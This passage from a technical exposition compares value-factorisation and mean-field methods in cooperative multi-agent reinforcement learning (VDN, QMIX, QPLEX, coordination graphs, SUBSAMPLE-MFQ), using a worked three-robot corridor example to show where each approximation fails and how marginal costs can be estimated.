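The simplest factorisation is a sum with one term per agent. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) trains neural networks of this form, known as VDN:

$$Q(s,a) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,a_i).$$

The algorithm trains only on the team's reward, adjusting all the $Q_i$ together until their sum predicts that reward. For eight agents with twenty actions each, this takes a total of 160 numbers per state. The sum is largest when each $Q_i$ is largest, so each agent can pick the best of its own twenty actions.

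In an additive function, an agent's action has the same effect whatever the others do. In the three-robot example, the first robot to switch from corridor B to corridor A lowers the total by 1.5 minutes, the second raises it by 0.5 and the third raises it by 2.5. An additive function can represent only one such change per robot. A least-squares fit to all eight joint actions gives a total of $6 + 0.5x$ minutes when $x$ robots use A, so each switch to A adds half a minute. Minimizing this fitted total puts every robot on B, where the predicted total is 6 minutes but the true total is 7.5. Putting one robot on A would give a true total of 6.

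Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derive what the fit converges to when the agents chose independently while collecting the data and tried every joint action. If all the agents see the state, then

$$Q_i(s,b) = \bar y_i(s,b) - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar y(s),$$

apart from constants that cancel in the sum. Here $\bar y_i(s,b)$ is the average training target when agent $i$ took action $b$, and $\bar y(s)$ is the average over all the data. In the corridors, the average total is 7 minutes when a given robot takes A, 6.5 when it takes B and 6.75 overall. The fitted terms are therefore $7 - 4.5 = 2.5$ minutes for A and $6.5 - 4.5 = 2$ for B.

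Additive training thus estimates the average value of each action without writing out the full sum, which has 1.28 billion terms for eight agents. It also subtracts a baseline, much as the counterfactual advantage does. But the result is an average over situations, so a robot that enters an empty corridor A gets the same half-minute penalty as one that enters behind two others.

An additive function also cannot distinguish the marginal cost with re-optimisation from the marginal cost without it, even if we add absence as an extra action. Under such a function, each agent's best action doesn't depend on who else is there, so the others have no reason to change their actions when one agent is removed, and the two costs come out equal. For the robot on A at the optimum, the true marginal cost is 2.5 minutes with re-optimisation and 1 minute without.

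### The fit depends on the data

The half-minute figure comes from data in which each robot chose A half of the time. If each robot chose A with probability $p$, the fitted effect of choosing A is $-1.5 + 4p$ minutes. Under this fit, all three robots go to A when $p$ is below 3/8, for a total of 9 minutes, and all go to B when $p$ is above 3/8, so no value of $p$ leads to the optimum.

Fitting to data from near the optimum does lead to the optimum. Suppose robot 1 takes A nine times out of ten and the others take it one time in ten. The fitted effect of A is then $-1.1$ minutes for robot 1 and $+0.5$ for each of the others, so the fit keeps robot 1 on A and the others on B. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the agents explore little enough, some additive function leads to the optimal policy, and refitting to the data this policy generates gives the same function again.

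The result does not guarantee that training will find this function. If all three robots prefer B and try A one time in ten, the fitted effect of A is $-1.1$ minutes for each of them, so they all switch to A. Refitting on the new data gives an effect of $+2.1$ minutes, so they all switch back. An algorithm that refits from fresh data each time would alternate between totals of 7.5 and 9 minutes.

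Errors can also build up in games with several steps, because the training target for one step includes the best value that the current fit predicts for the next. That prediction can be too optimistic for exactly the joint action with the highest predicted value, like the 6 minutes for three robots on B, and the error then enters the next round of targets. Wang and colleagues construct a game with two agents and two states in which, on uniformly random data, the additive values grow without limit whenever the discount factor exceeds 0.8.

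### Monotonic mixing

QMIX replaces the sum by a more flexible function:

$$Q(s,a) \approx f_s\big(Q_1(s,a_1),\dots,Q_n(s,a_n)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) compute $f_s$ with a mixing network that has non-negative weights, which other networks calculate from the state. Raising any $Q_i$ never lowers the result, so each agent can still maximise its own term separately, and the search remains linear in the number of agents.

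This form can represent any game in which each agent ranks its own actions the same way whatever the others do. Rashid and colleagues illustrate the limit with two small two-agent games.

| Joint action | Reward in game 1 | Reward in game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 0 | 2 |
| One chooses A, the other B | 1 | 1 |
| Both choose B | 8 | 8 |

In game 1, B is always the better choice, so monotonic mixing can represent the rewards exactly. No additive function can represent them, because that would require $0 + 8$ to equal $1 + 1$. In an example from *QMIX* (2018), one agent first chooses between game 1 and a game whose reward is always 7. The least-squares additive fit to game 1 predicts only 6.5 for its best joint action, so VDN chooses the other game and gets 7, while QMIX gets 8.

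In game 2, A is better if the other agent chooses A, and B is better otherwise. No monotonic function represents this exactly. The better choice of corridor also depends on the other robots, since corridor A is better for the team only if no other robot is on it. The table compares the least-squares fits to all eight joint actions.

| Robots on A | True total | Additive fit | Monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
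| 0 | 7.5 | 6 | 6.375 |
| 1 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.375 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 9 |

The monotonic fit has less than a third of the additive fit's squared error, but every robot still picks B, and the team takes 7.5 minutes. The fit's error is lowest when every robot ranks B above A. With that ranking, it can't represent the total falling as the first robot moves to A, so it averages the first two rows.

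Partial observation tightens the restriction. Zhou, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *PAC*, note that an agent that can't tell two states apart has to rank its actions the same way in both. If a robot can't see which corridor is blocked, no mixing network can correct its ranking, even one that receives the full state. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) gives some joint actions more weight during training, which brings the training data closer to what a nearly greedy policy would generate. In an example with two indistinguishable states, Zhou and colleagues found that such weights improved the fit in one state and worsened it in the other.

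### Every function with the right maximum

Additive and monotonic functions both satisfy the individual-global-max condition, which means that if each agent takes the best action under its own $Q_i$, the resulting joint action is best under $Q$. QTRAN and QPLEX are designed to cover every function with this property.

QPLEX splits each $Q_i$ into its maximum, $V_i(s)$, and the shortfall of the chosen action, $A_i(s,a_i) = Q_i(s,a_i) - V_i(s)$, which is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for QPLEX that is equivalent to

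$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i} V_i(s) + \sum_{i} \lambda_i(s,a)\,A_i(s,a_i), \qquad \lambda_i(s,a) > 0.$$

Every departure from an individually best action lowers the total value, so the maximum is easy to find. The weights $\lambda_i$ set the size of each reduction and may depend on the whole joint action. In the corridor example, suppose robot 1 prefers A, the others prefer B, and any departure has an unweighted shortfall of 1. A weight of 1.5 for robot 1 when all three take B gives the correct total of 7.5 minutes, and a weight of 0.5 for robot 2 when it joins robot 1 on A gives 6.5. This form can reproduce the example exactly except for the tie between the three optimal arrangements, which it can approximate arbitrarily closely.

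With this flexibility, the weights again have $m^n$ possible inputs, which is the problem factorisation was meant to solve. The size of $A_i$ also doesn't measure how much an action lowers the team's value, because doubling every shortfall and halving every weight leaves $Q$ unchanged. To measure that, we have to change the action and evaluate $Q$ again.

QTRAN learns an unrestricted $Q$ alongside an additive function that has to match $Q$ at the best joint action and be at least as high everywhere else. In *QTRAN* (2019), this method finds the optimum of a game with two agents and three actions each, on which VDN fails. Enforcing the requirement exactly takes one constraint for each joint action, so the practical version uses soft penalties. Rashid and colleagues report that these are hard to optimise and that QTRAN does poorly in StarCraft battles.

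Wang and colleagues found the opposite on nine StarCraft maps, where QTRAN and QPLEX did best and VDN did badly. But they trained on fixed datasets and gave every agent the full state, so the two results need not conflict. They also prove that fitting with the whole class of functions that have the individual-global-max property leads to the optimal value function if the data cover every joint action. With eight agents and twenty actions each, the data would have to cover 25.6 billion joint actions per state.

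### Pairs of agents

In the corridors, what matters is which robots use A together. Let $x_i$ be 1 if robot $i$ takes A and 0 if it takes B. The total is exactly

$$7.5 - 1.5\sum_i x_i + 2\sum_{i<j} x_i x_j.$$

This formula reproduces all three true effects of one more robot on A. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, learn functions of this form with neural networks. Leaving out scaling factors, they use

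$$Q(s,a) \approx \sum_i f_i(s,a_i) + \sum_{\{i,j\}\in E} f_{ij}(s,a_i,a_j),$$

where $E$ is the set of linked pairs. One network computes the payoffs for every pair, so experience with one pair helps to train the rest.

The agents can no longer maximise separately, so they pass messages. For each action a neighbour can take, an agent sends that neighbour the best total that the sender's side of the graph can reach if the neighbour takes that action. With $k$ rounds of messages, this takes on the order of $k\,m\,(n+m)\,|E|$ steps. For eight agents with twenty actions each, all 28 links and eight rounds, that is about 125,000 steps.

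Message passing is exact on graphs without cycles. With cycles, the messages may not converge, although subtracting their average before sending them often helps. According to *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (2021), repeating the whole exchange for every decision takes too much computation and communication for most applications with limited resources. According to *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022), message passing only works for sums, so one can't simply add a mixing network on top of the pairwise values.

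Yang and colleagues guarantee an exact search by allowing only graphs without cycles, which have at most $n-1$ links. They compensate by letting the algorithm choose a different graph in each state. In the corridors, this means dropping one of the three links. Without the link between robots 2 and 3, the least-squares fit is

$$7 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5(x_2+x_3) + 2x_1(x_2+x_3).$$

The fitted value is lowest when robot 1 takes A and the others take B. This assignment is optimal, but the fit predicts 5.5 minutes instead of 6. The marginal costs have larger errors. If robot 1 is on B and robot 3 is on A, the fit implies that robot 2 would save half a minute by joining robot 3, but it would actually add half a minute.

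Böhmer and colleagues tested their method on a hunt in which eight agents chase eight prey. Two adjacent agents that attack together earn 10, but an agent that attacks alone incurs a penalty. If an agent's partner attacks with probability $q$ and the penalty is 2, the expected reward for attacking is $10q - 2(1-q)$, which is negative when $q$ is below 1/6. Early in training the partners act almost at random, so attacking looks bad on average and the agents stop attacking before they learn to do it together, a failure called relative overgeneralisation.

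The additive form did as well as the graph with all pairs when there was no penalty, but it failed completely at penalties of 1.5 or more. At a penalty of 2, QMIX also earned no reward, while every run with all pairs solved the task. When the graph was only a line, ring or star, some runs succeeded but others failed, perhaps because their successful early attacks happened to involve agents without a link. In StarCraft, the links made little difference, and Böhmer and colleagues conclude that those battles probably do not involve relative overgeneralisation.

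### Sums of products

*Tesseract* (2021) treats $Q$ in each state as a table with one dimension per agent, and approximates it by a sum of $k$ products:

$$Q(s,a) \approx \sum_{r=1}^{k}\prod_{i=1}^{n} g_{r,i}(s,a_i).$$

For eight agents with twenty actions, this takes $160k$ numbers per state. *Model based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Tensor Decompositions* (2021) uses one such decomposition for all states, which takes fewer numbers if the states share structure.

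Two products are enough for the corridors. When $x$ robots use A, the total to two decimal places is

$$1.67 \times 1.69^{x} + 5.83 \times 0.545^{x}.$$

Each robot that moves to A multiplies the first term by 1.69 and the second by 0.545. A single product of this kind could only rise or only fall as $x$ increases, so it would miss the optimum at an intermediate $x$.

This form makes averages easy to compute when the agents choose independently. The average of a product is then the product of the averages, so computing the average value of an action takes only one small sum per agent and product. Finding the maximum is NP-hard in general, because any sum of pairwise payoffs can be written in this form with at most $m$ products per pair, and maximizing such a sum is already NP-hard.

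### How large are the errors?

Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the errors in one-step games with six agents. They trained each form on 100,000 random joint actions and found the joint action with the highest estimated value. The table shows how much reward the team would lose by taking that joint action, averaged over ten runs.

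| Game | Best reward | One term per agent | All pairs | All triples | One network for all joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 3 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Telegram | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Climb | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Penalty | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Radio | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the dispersion game, the agents should split evenly between two actions. Neither action is better on average, so the additive form gives no basis for choosing between them. In the radio game, neighbouring islands interfere if they broadcast at the same time, and splitting the joint value over pairs of agents is enough to find the best plan.

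The telegram game gives a reward of 6 if exactly one agent sends a telegram. For any one agent, staying silent is usually better, because another agent's telegram can then earn the reward. The least-squares fit with all pairs of agents predicts a reward of about 5.6 when nobody sends a telegram, but the true reward is 0. Adding triples doesn't help, because their terms in the fit are zero.

In the climb game, the reward is 6 if all six agents take a risky action, 3 if none does and 0 otherwise. Splitting the joint value over pairs of agents identifies the best joint action, while splitting it over triples does not, even though triples have the lower average error. The pairwise fit is in effect a parabola in the number of agents that take the risky action. It is high at zero and low in the middle, so it has to rise again, and it reaches 3.2 at six agents, compared with 2.1 at zero. The curve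 for triples is more flexible and fits the common cases better, but it falls below zero at six. The optimum is one of 729 joint actions, so a large error there hardly changes the average.

The single network for all joint actions has no such restrictions, but it needs more training. It failed in the climb game. In a firefighting game with 8,192 combinations of actions and private information, it found fewer of the optimal actions than the additive form did. The all-pairs form represented the firefighting game exactly, because at most two agents can reach any one house.

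### Choosing one agent at a time

Letting the agents choose in turn is an alternative to simplifying $Q$. Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a base policy, which is any simple rule that tells every agent what to do. Agent 1 picks its best action assuming that everyone else follows the base policy, now and later. Agent 2 then does the same, taking agent 1's new action as given, and so on. Each action's value comes from simulation. With $n$ agents and $m$ actions each, this takes $nm$ evaluations per joint decision instead of $m^n$.

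The resulting policy is never worse than the base policy. Each agent could keep its base action, so no agent's choice raises the expected cost of taking the current step and then following the base policy. The same holds for the whole game, by induction backwards from the last step.

In the corridors, suppose the base policy sends all three robots to B, for a total of 7.5 minutes. Robot 1 switches to A, which lowers the total to 6. Robots 2 and 3 then stay on B, because joining robot 1 on A would raise the total to 6.5. Every other starting point also leads to the optimum. The additive fit failed because it averaged over what the other robots might do, whereas here each robot responds to what they will actually do.

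Game 2 shows how the method can get stuck. If the base policy has both agents choose A, they earn 2. Switching to B alone would lower the reward to 1, so each agent stays with A and they never reach the reward of 8 for both choosing B. Each agent's marginal contribution is also higher for A when the other agent's action is fixed at A. The additive fit correctly picks B for both agents because B is better on average.

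Bertsekas calls such a policy agent-by-agent optimal, and thinks a simple base policy is unlikely to be one. But repeating the procedure, with each improved policy as the next base policy, produces policies that converge to an agent-by-agent optimal policy.

Choosing in turn also makes pivot charges quick to estimate. For eight agents with twenty actions each, one search with every agent and eight that each leave one out take $160 + 8 \times 140 = 1{,}280$ evaluations, compared with 35.8 billion for exhaustive search. In the corridors, this gives the exact charges. But if any of the nine searches gets stuck on a suboptimal joint choice, the difference between two totals can be much too high or too low.

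### Letting agents respond to earlier choices

The two agents in game 2 would reach 8 if agent 2 had a rule for responding to each of agent 1's actions. Agent 2's best response to B is B, so agent 1 would compare 2 with 8. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) shows which agents need to see which earlier choices for this to work in general.

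Their example has three agents in a line, with payoffs between neighbours. The team earns 2 if all choose 0 and 1.2 if all choose 1, but when all choose 1, no agent gains by switching alone. If agent 2 sees agent 1's choice and agent 3 sees agent 2's, each does best by copying the choice it sees. Agent 1 can then move the whole team to 0 by switching, so only the outcome worth 2 is stable. If agents 1 and 3 choose first and agent 2 sees both choices, the team can remain stuck at 1.2.

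The condition is that each agent must see the choice of every earlier agent that is linked, in the coordination graph of $Q$, to that agent or to any agent that chooses later. In the failed arrangement, agent 3 would have had to see the choice of agent 1, because agent 2 chooses after both and is linked to both. Ding and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, a joint policy is globally optimal if no agent can improve its response to any combination of the choices it sees, including combinations that never occur in play.

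The amount of computation again depends on the graph. Eight agents in a line with twenty actions each need 141 responses per state, one for agent 1 and twenty for each of the others. If every pair interacts, they need 1.35 billion. Finding the order with the fewest dependencies is as hard as finding the best order for variable elimination.

Agents can also escape a bad equilibrium if each assumes that the others will cooperate. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) applies this idea to games in which all the agents prefer the same outcomes. In its example, two hunters earn 4 each by hunting a stag together. A hunter who goes for the stag alone earns 0, while the other earns 3. If neither goes for it, they earn 2 each. With a partner who chooses at random, a hunter earns 2 on average by going for the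 stag and 2.5 by not going for it. If the hunter assumes that the partner will do what is best for the hunter, these values become 4 and 3, so the hunter learns to go for the stag.

Finding the others' most helpful actions requires searching $m^{n-1}$ combinations. To avoid this, Christianos and colleagues also tried a version that learns a deep coordination graph and searches it by message passing. Its returns were the second highest in their tests, behind those of the version that searches every combination.

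The assumption doesn't help when several joint actions are equally good. In the corridors, a robot that takes A can expect a total of 6 minutes if the others take B, and a robot that takes B can also expect 6 if one of the others takes A. Neither choice looks better, so these values don't determine which robot should take A.

### When the parts are nearly independent

Some methods come with a bound on the loss when a split is only approximately right. Tkachuk, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Planning in Combinatorial Action Spaces*, plan with a simulator that can return to any state it has already visited. They describe each state and joint action by $d$ numerical features that are sums of one part per agent, and assume that a weighted sum of these features approximates the $Q$ of every policy to within $\varepsilon$. The amount of computation then grows polynomially with the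 sum of the agents' numbers of actions, not with their product. In one of their algorithms, the loss compared with the optimal policy is on the order of

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, n\sqrt{d}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which is $n$ times the bound for a version that goes through all the joint actions. If the features are exact, $\varepsilon$ is zero, but the planner needs about $n^2$ times as many simulator queries as that version.

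A split into subteams can keep the strongest interactions. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Correlated Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Subteams*, let the agents within a subteam respond to one another's choices, while different subteams choose independently. They assume that the reward and the transition probabilities are sums of one term per subteam, up to errors of at most $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_P$. With $K$ subteams and $|S|$ states, they prove that a regularised form of policy-gradient training ends up within

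$$2\lambda M\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} 2^{|C_k|} - K\Big) + 2K\left(\frac{\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,|S|\,\epsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)$$

of the optimum. Here $|C_k|$ is the size of subteam $k$, $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularisation, and $M$ measures how much policies can differ in the states they visit.

Larger subteams leave out fewer interactions, which reduces the errors in the second term, but they increase the first term. For eight agents, the bracket in the first term is 8 if each agent acts alone, 12 with four pairs, 30 with two groups of four and 255 with a single team. Weaker regularisation can offset this increase, but it slows training.

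In the corridors, putting robots 1 and 2 in one subteam and robot 3 in another leaves an error of 1 minute in the total, which is no smaller than the smallest worst-case error of a fully additive form. With two subteams and one step, the second term of the bound is 4 minutes. Even the worst joint action is only 3 minutes above the optimum, so the bound guarantees nothing here. The bound is informative only if the subteams barely affect one another. Chen and colleagues also tested a method that forms new subteams as the situation changes, based on what the agents observe. It did better than standard algorithms on several benchmarks, but it drops some of the assumptions behind the bound.

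## When can many agents be replaced by their average?

When there are many agents, each may affect all the others, but only slightly. A robot sharing a building with 10,000 others needs to know how many are in each corridor, but not which ones. The mean-field approximation therefore replaces the individual other agents with the distribution of their states and actions. This makes it possible to train very large teams, but an accurate average is not enough to calculate one agent's marginal cost to the rest.

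### Mean-field Q-learning

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start by writing agent $i$'s value as an average over its $N_i$ neighbours, with one term per pair:

$$Q_i(s,a) = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{k} Q_i(s,a_i,a_k).$$

Yang and colleagues represent each neighbour's action as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the chosen action. The average of these lists, the mean action $\bar a_i$, gives the share of neighbours taking each action. In a Taylor expansion around the mean action, the first-order term vanishes because the neighbours' deviations from their own mean sum to zero. Yang and colleagues drop the second-order remainder, which leaves $Q_i(s,a_i,\bar a_i)$. With twenty actions, the network takes 40 numbers as input in addition to the state, whether there are 7 neighbours or 7,000.

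The dropped remainder need not cause any error. The pairwise formula uses the same function for every neighbour, so its value depends only on how many neighbours take each action, and the mean action contains that information. The key assumption is that the neighbours are interchangeable. Another limit, according to the 2020 survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, is that the mean action leaves out the distribution of the agents' states. If the state $s$ lists every agent's position, the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

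During training, each agent computes the mean action from its neighbours' latest choices, favours actions with high values of $Q_i$, and updates $Q_i$ from the reward it receives. Yang and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium if every one-step game in training has an equilibrium that is either best for everyone or a saddle point. They call this a strong constraint, but report that it did not seem necessary for convergence in practice.

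In one test by Yang and colleagues, each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the team's reward for a sum of $x$ is $x\,e^{-(x-400)^2/200^2}$. With 100 agents, every method did well. With 500 and 1,000, the two mean-field methods still did well, but four other methods failed, including a variant of the centralised critics of Lowe and colleagues. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to noise from the other agents' exploration, but the tests also differ in where the agents start. The reward is highest at a sum of about 445. Random choices by 100 agents add up to about 450, which is nearly optimal before any training, while those by 1,000 agents add up to about 4,500, where the reward is practically zero.

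In simulated battles between armies of 64 agents, mean-field Q-learning beat independent Q-learning, in which each agent ignores the others' actions. But independent Q-learning did far better than the mean-field actor-critic, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered at least as much as using the mean field.

### A smaller table and its error

Suppose each of $n$ agents has $d$ possible combinations of state and action. The joint table then has $d^n$ entries. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) describes the mean-field alternative, which records only the share of agents in each combination. Every share is a multiple of $1/n$, so the table has on the order of $n^d$ entries. For 10,000 robots with three states and two actions each, $d$ is 6, and the table shrinks from $6^{10{,}000}$ entries, a number with 7,782 digits,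 to about $10^{24}$.

This step is exact if the agents are alike, for the same reason that counting interchangeable robots is exact. The error comes from treating a finite population as infinite and its shares as certain. If 100 robots each toss a coin to choose a corridor, the share in corridor A typically differs from one half by 0.05, compared with 0.005 for 10,000 robots. This deviation shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, as does the error that Anand and colleagues cite for mean-field methods.

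This rate requires similar agents, an influence per agent that shrinks as $1/n$, and rewards and transitions that change smoothly with the shares. Suppose corridor A jams as soon as more than half of the robots use it, which breaks the smoothness condition. If every robot chooses its corridor by tossing a coin, exactly half of them use A in the mean-field calculation, and nothing jams. In reality, A jams on about half of all days, however many robots there are.

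### Learning on a sample of the agents

A table with $10^{24}$ entries is still far too large, so Anand and colleagues' algorithm, SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, shrinks it further by learning on only $k$ of the $n$ local agents. Their setting has one global agent, such as a dispatcher, and $n$ similar local agents. The team's reward is a term for the global agent plus the average of the local agents' rewards.

The algorithm first picks $k$ local agents, ignores the rest, and fills in a mean-field table for those $k$ by value iteration. To update an entry, it draws several possible next states from a simulator, finds the best value the current table gives for each one, and adds the discounted average of these values to the immediate reward. It repeats this for the whole table until the values settle. When the table for individual agents, with $d^k$ combinations, is smaller than the mean-field table, the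 algorithm uses the smaller table instead.

The full team then uses what the small team learned. At every step, the global agent draws a new random sample of $k$ local agents, looks up the best joint action for their states and carries out its own part. Each local agent does the same with a sample of $k-1$ other local agents, so no agent needs to observe the whole population.

Let $R$ be the largest possible reward and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$. If each local agent has $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions and the global agent has $|A_g|$ actions, the resulting policy's value falls short of the optimum, with high probability, by at most

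$$R H^2 \sqrt{\frac{L}{2k}\Big(1-\frac{k-1}{n}\Big)} + \frac{4}{\sqrt k}, \qquad L = \ln\big(40\,R H^2\,|A_g|\,|A|\,|S|\big) + \big(|A|+\tfrac12\big)\ln k.$$

The factor $1-(k-1)/n$ is at most 1, so the bound is of order $1/\sqrt k$, apart from logarithms, for any number of agents. If $k$ grows as $\log n$, the learning time grows only as a power of $\log n$. For the 10,000 robots, $\log n$ is about 9, and $9^6$ is 531,441. But the gap then shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, so squaring the number of agents reduces it by less than a third.

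The constants in the bound are also large. Take local agents with five states and three actions, a global agent with five actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.95. The total discounted reward can't exceed 20, but the bound only falls below 20 when $k$ is above about 9,000. The theorem shows how the gap shrinks, but it doesn't show that a small sample is enough in a given application.

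Small samples worked well in simulations. On a grid with eight local agents, the reward rose with $k$ and, for $k$ below 8, was only slightly lower than with the full calculation. The reward also rose with $k$ in a version of the number-picking game with 50 agents. Neither test had enough agents to make sampling essential.

The theorem also assumes that a local agent's reward and next state depend only on its own state and action and on the global agent's state. A local agent can therefore impose an external cost on the others only by changing the global agent's actions. Robots that delay each other in a corridor do not fit this model directly.

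### Equilibria when the dispatcher sees only a sample

In SUBSAMPLE-MFQ, the local agents also sample one another's states. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) studies teams in which each local agent sees only its own state and the global agent's. The global agent sees $k$ local agents at a time. The best policy for the whole team may need more information than the agents have, so the goal is an approximate Nash equilibrium instead.

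Anand and Karmarkar's algorithm first trains the global agent on a sample of $k$ local agents while holding the local agents' shared policy fixed. It then trains the local policy while holding the global agent's policy fixed, and repeats the two steps. It accepts a new policy only if the estimated value rises by more than a set margin, and stops when an update makes too little difference. Because all the agents share the same reward, each accepted change improves the team's value, so the algorithm can't cycle through the same policies. Anand and Karmarkar prove that it reaches an equilibrium with an error of order $1/\sqrt k$.

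The first test used a warehouse with 1,000 robots in five zones, where a dispatcher chooses which zone gets priority. Rewards generally rose as the sample size $k$ went from 1 to 50. With $k = 35$, the dispatcher gave priority to the most crowded zone more than twice as often as with $k = 1$. The second test used 500 robots, continuous positions, and neural networks in place of tables. Rewards also rose with the sample size there, although the theorem doesn't cover that case.

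An error that is small for the team's average can still be large for one robot. In the 1,000-robot test, a robot that earned nothing would lower the average reward by only about 0.01 per step, so even a small tolerance on the average barely limits that robot's behaviour. The algorithm accounts for this by training the local policy to within $1/(n\sqrt k)$. But Anand and Karmarkar's bound on the samples needed for that training grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so it includes a factor of $n^2$. Their bound for the whole algorithm has no such factor, which is hard to reconcile with the training bound.

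### Agents that differ

If there are a few types of agent, we can include the type in each agent's state. This multiplies $d$, and so the exponent in the table's size, by the number of types. Anand and colleagues calculate that with $k$ of order $\log n$, the learning time stays polynomial in $n$ for up to about $\log n/\log\log n$ types. Ignoring constants, that is five types for a million agents. A sample can also miss rare types. A type that makes up 1% of the population appears in only 13% of samples of 14 agents.

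Often the agents are alike, but each interacts more with some than with others. A graphon describes this by giving each agent a position between 0 and 1 and specifying how strongly agents at $x$ and $y$ interact, written $W(x,y)$. For cars on a road, $W$ could fall with distance. Each agent then has its own average of the others, weighted by how strongly they interact with it.

In *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026), each agent samples $\kappa$ others with probabilities proportional to these weights. If a robot is affected only by the ten others in its aisle, out of 1,000, a uniform sample of eight misses all ten 92% of the time, while a weighted sample contains only robots from that aisle. The gap to the optimal policy is again of order $1/\sqrt\kappa$. Anand and colleagues argue that this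 rate may be the best possible, because sampling every agent gives the known $1/\sqrt n$ rate, but they leave a matching lower bound to future work.

In a simulation with 25 robots on a grid, rewards were close to those of the full calculation once the number of samples, $\kappa$, reached about 8. Each robot had at most eight others within its radius of interaction, so this result doesn't show that eight samples would be enough in a dense crowd.

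### A few influential agents

Averaging fails for an agent whose influence does not shrink as the population grows. Suppose corridor A takes $3x/n$ minutes when $x$ of the $n$ robots use it, and corridor B still takes 2.5 minutes. With three robots, this is the original example. With 10,000, the best plan puts 4,167 robots on A, for a total of 19,792 minutes. If a truck then blocks corridor A, all the robots have to take B, and the total rises to 25,000 minutes. The truck's marginal cost is therefore 5,208 minutes, even though the truck is only one of 10,001 agents and hardly changes their average.

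The solution is to keep the truck as a separate agent and average only the robots, much as SUBSAMPLE-MFQ keeps its global agent separate. With $f$ influential agents that have $m$ actions each, this multiplies the number of table entries by $m^f$ and by the number of their states, so it is practical as long as $f$ is small.

### Why subtracting two averages fails

Suppose we want one robot's marginal cost, and a mean-field method estimates the average travel time to within 0.01 minutes. For 10,000 robots, the total could be off by 100 minutes, so the difference between the totals with and without the robot could be off by 200. The estimate for the truck would still be useful, at 5,208 minutes give or take 200. But for an ordinary robot, whose true marginal cost is 2.5 minutes, the estimate could be anywhere between −197.5 and 202.5.

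More agents make this worse. If the error in the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the error in the total grows as $\sqrt n$. If the error in the average is instead of order $1/\sqrt k$, the error in the total is of order $n/\sqrt k$. Reducing that to one minute would require $k$ to be about $n^2$, far more than the number of agents. The two errors may largely cancel in practice, but the theorems bound each one separately and don't guarantee that they cancel.

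It helps to do the subtraction in the difference reward before approximating. In a congestion problem, as *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes, an agent affects only the resource it chose, so the terms for all other resources cancel exactly. Errors in estimating the traffic on those resources therefore don't affect the result.

### The derivative gives the marginal cost directly

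Differentiating the mean-field cost avoids the subtraction altogether. The following derivation is for the corridors, but its first step is general. Let $M_z$ be the number of agents of kind $z$ (in a given state and taking a given action) divided by a fixed $n$, and let the total cost be $n\,F(M)$. Adding one agent of kind $z$ raises $M_z$ by $1/n$, so the total changes by

$$n\left[F\!\left(M + \tfrac{1}{n}e_z\right) - F(M)\right] \approx \frac{\partial F}{\partial M_z},$$

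where $e_z$ is 1 for kind $z$ and 0 for all others. The two factors of $n$ cancel, and if $F$ is smooth, the error of the approximation is of order $1/n$. This is the reason that a critic's derivative with respect to a count, which Nguyen and colleagues use for credit assignment, becomes more accurate in large populations.

In the corridors, $F = 3M_A^2 + 2.5M_B$. Its derivative gives a robot's marginal cost, which is $6M_A$ on A and 2.5 on B. These are equal at the optimum, so $M_A = 5/12$. A robot on A travels for $3M_A = 1.25$ minutes, and the other 1.25 minutes of its marginal cost are the delay it adds for the other robots. This external cost is the marginal-cost toll in the limit of a large population.

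The exact charges approach the same figure. In the table, A's travel time for a given number of users stays the same when a robot leaves.

| Robots | Robots on A at the optimum | External cost, others frozen | Pivot charge for a robot on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 120 | 50 | 1.225 | 1.25 |
| Limit | 5/12 of all robots | 1.25 | 1.25 |

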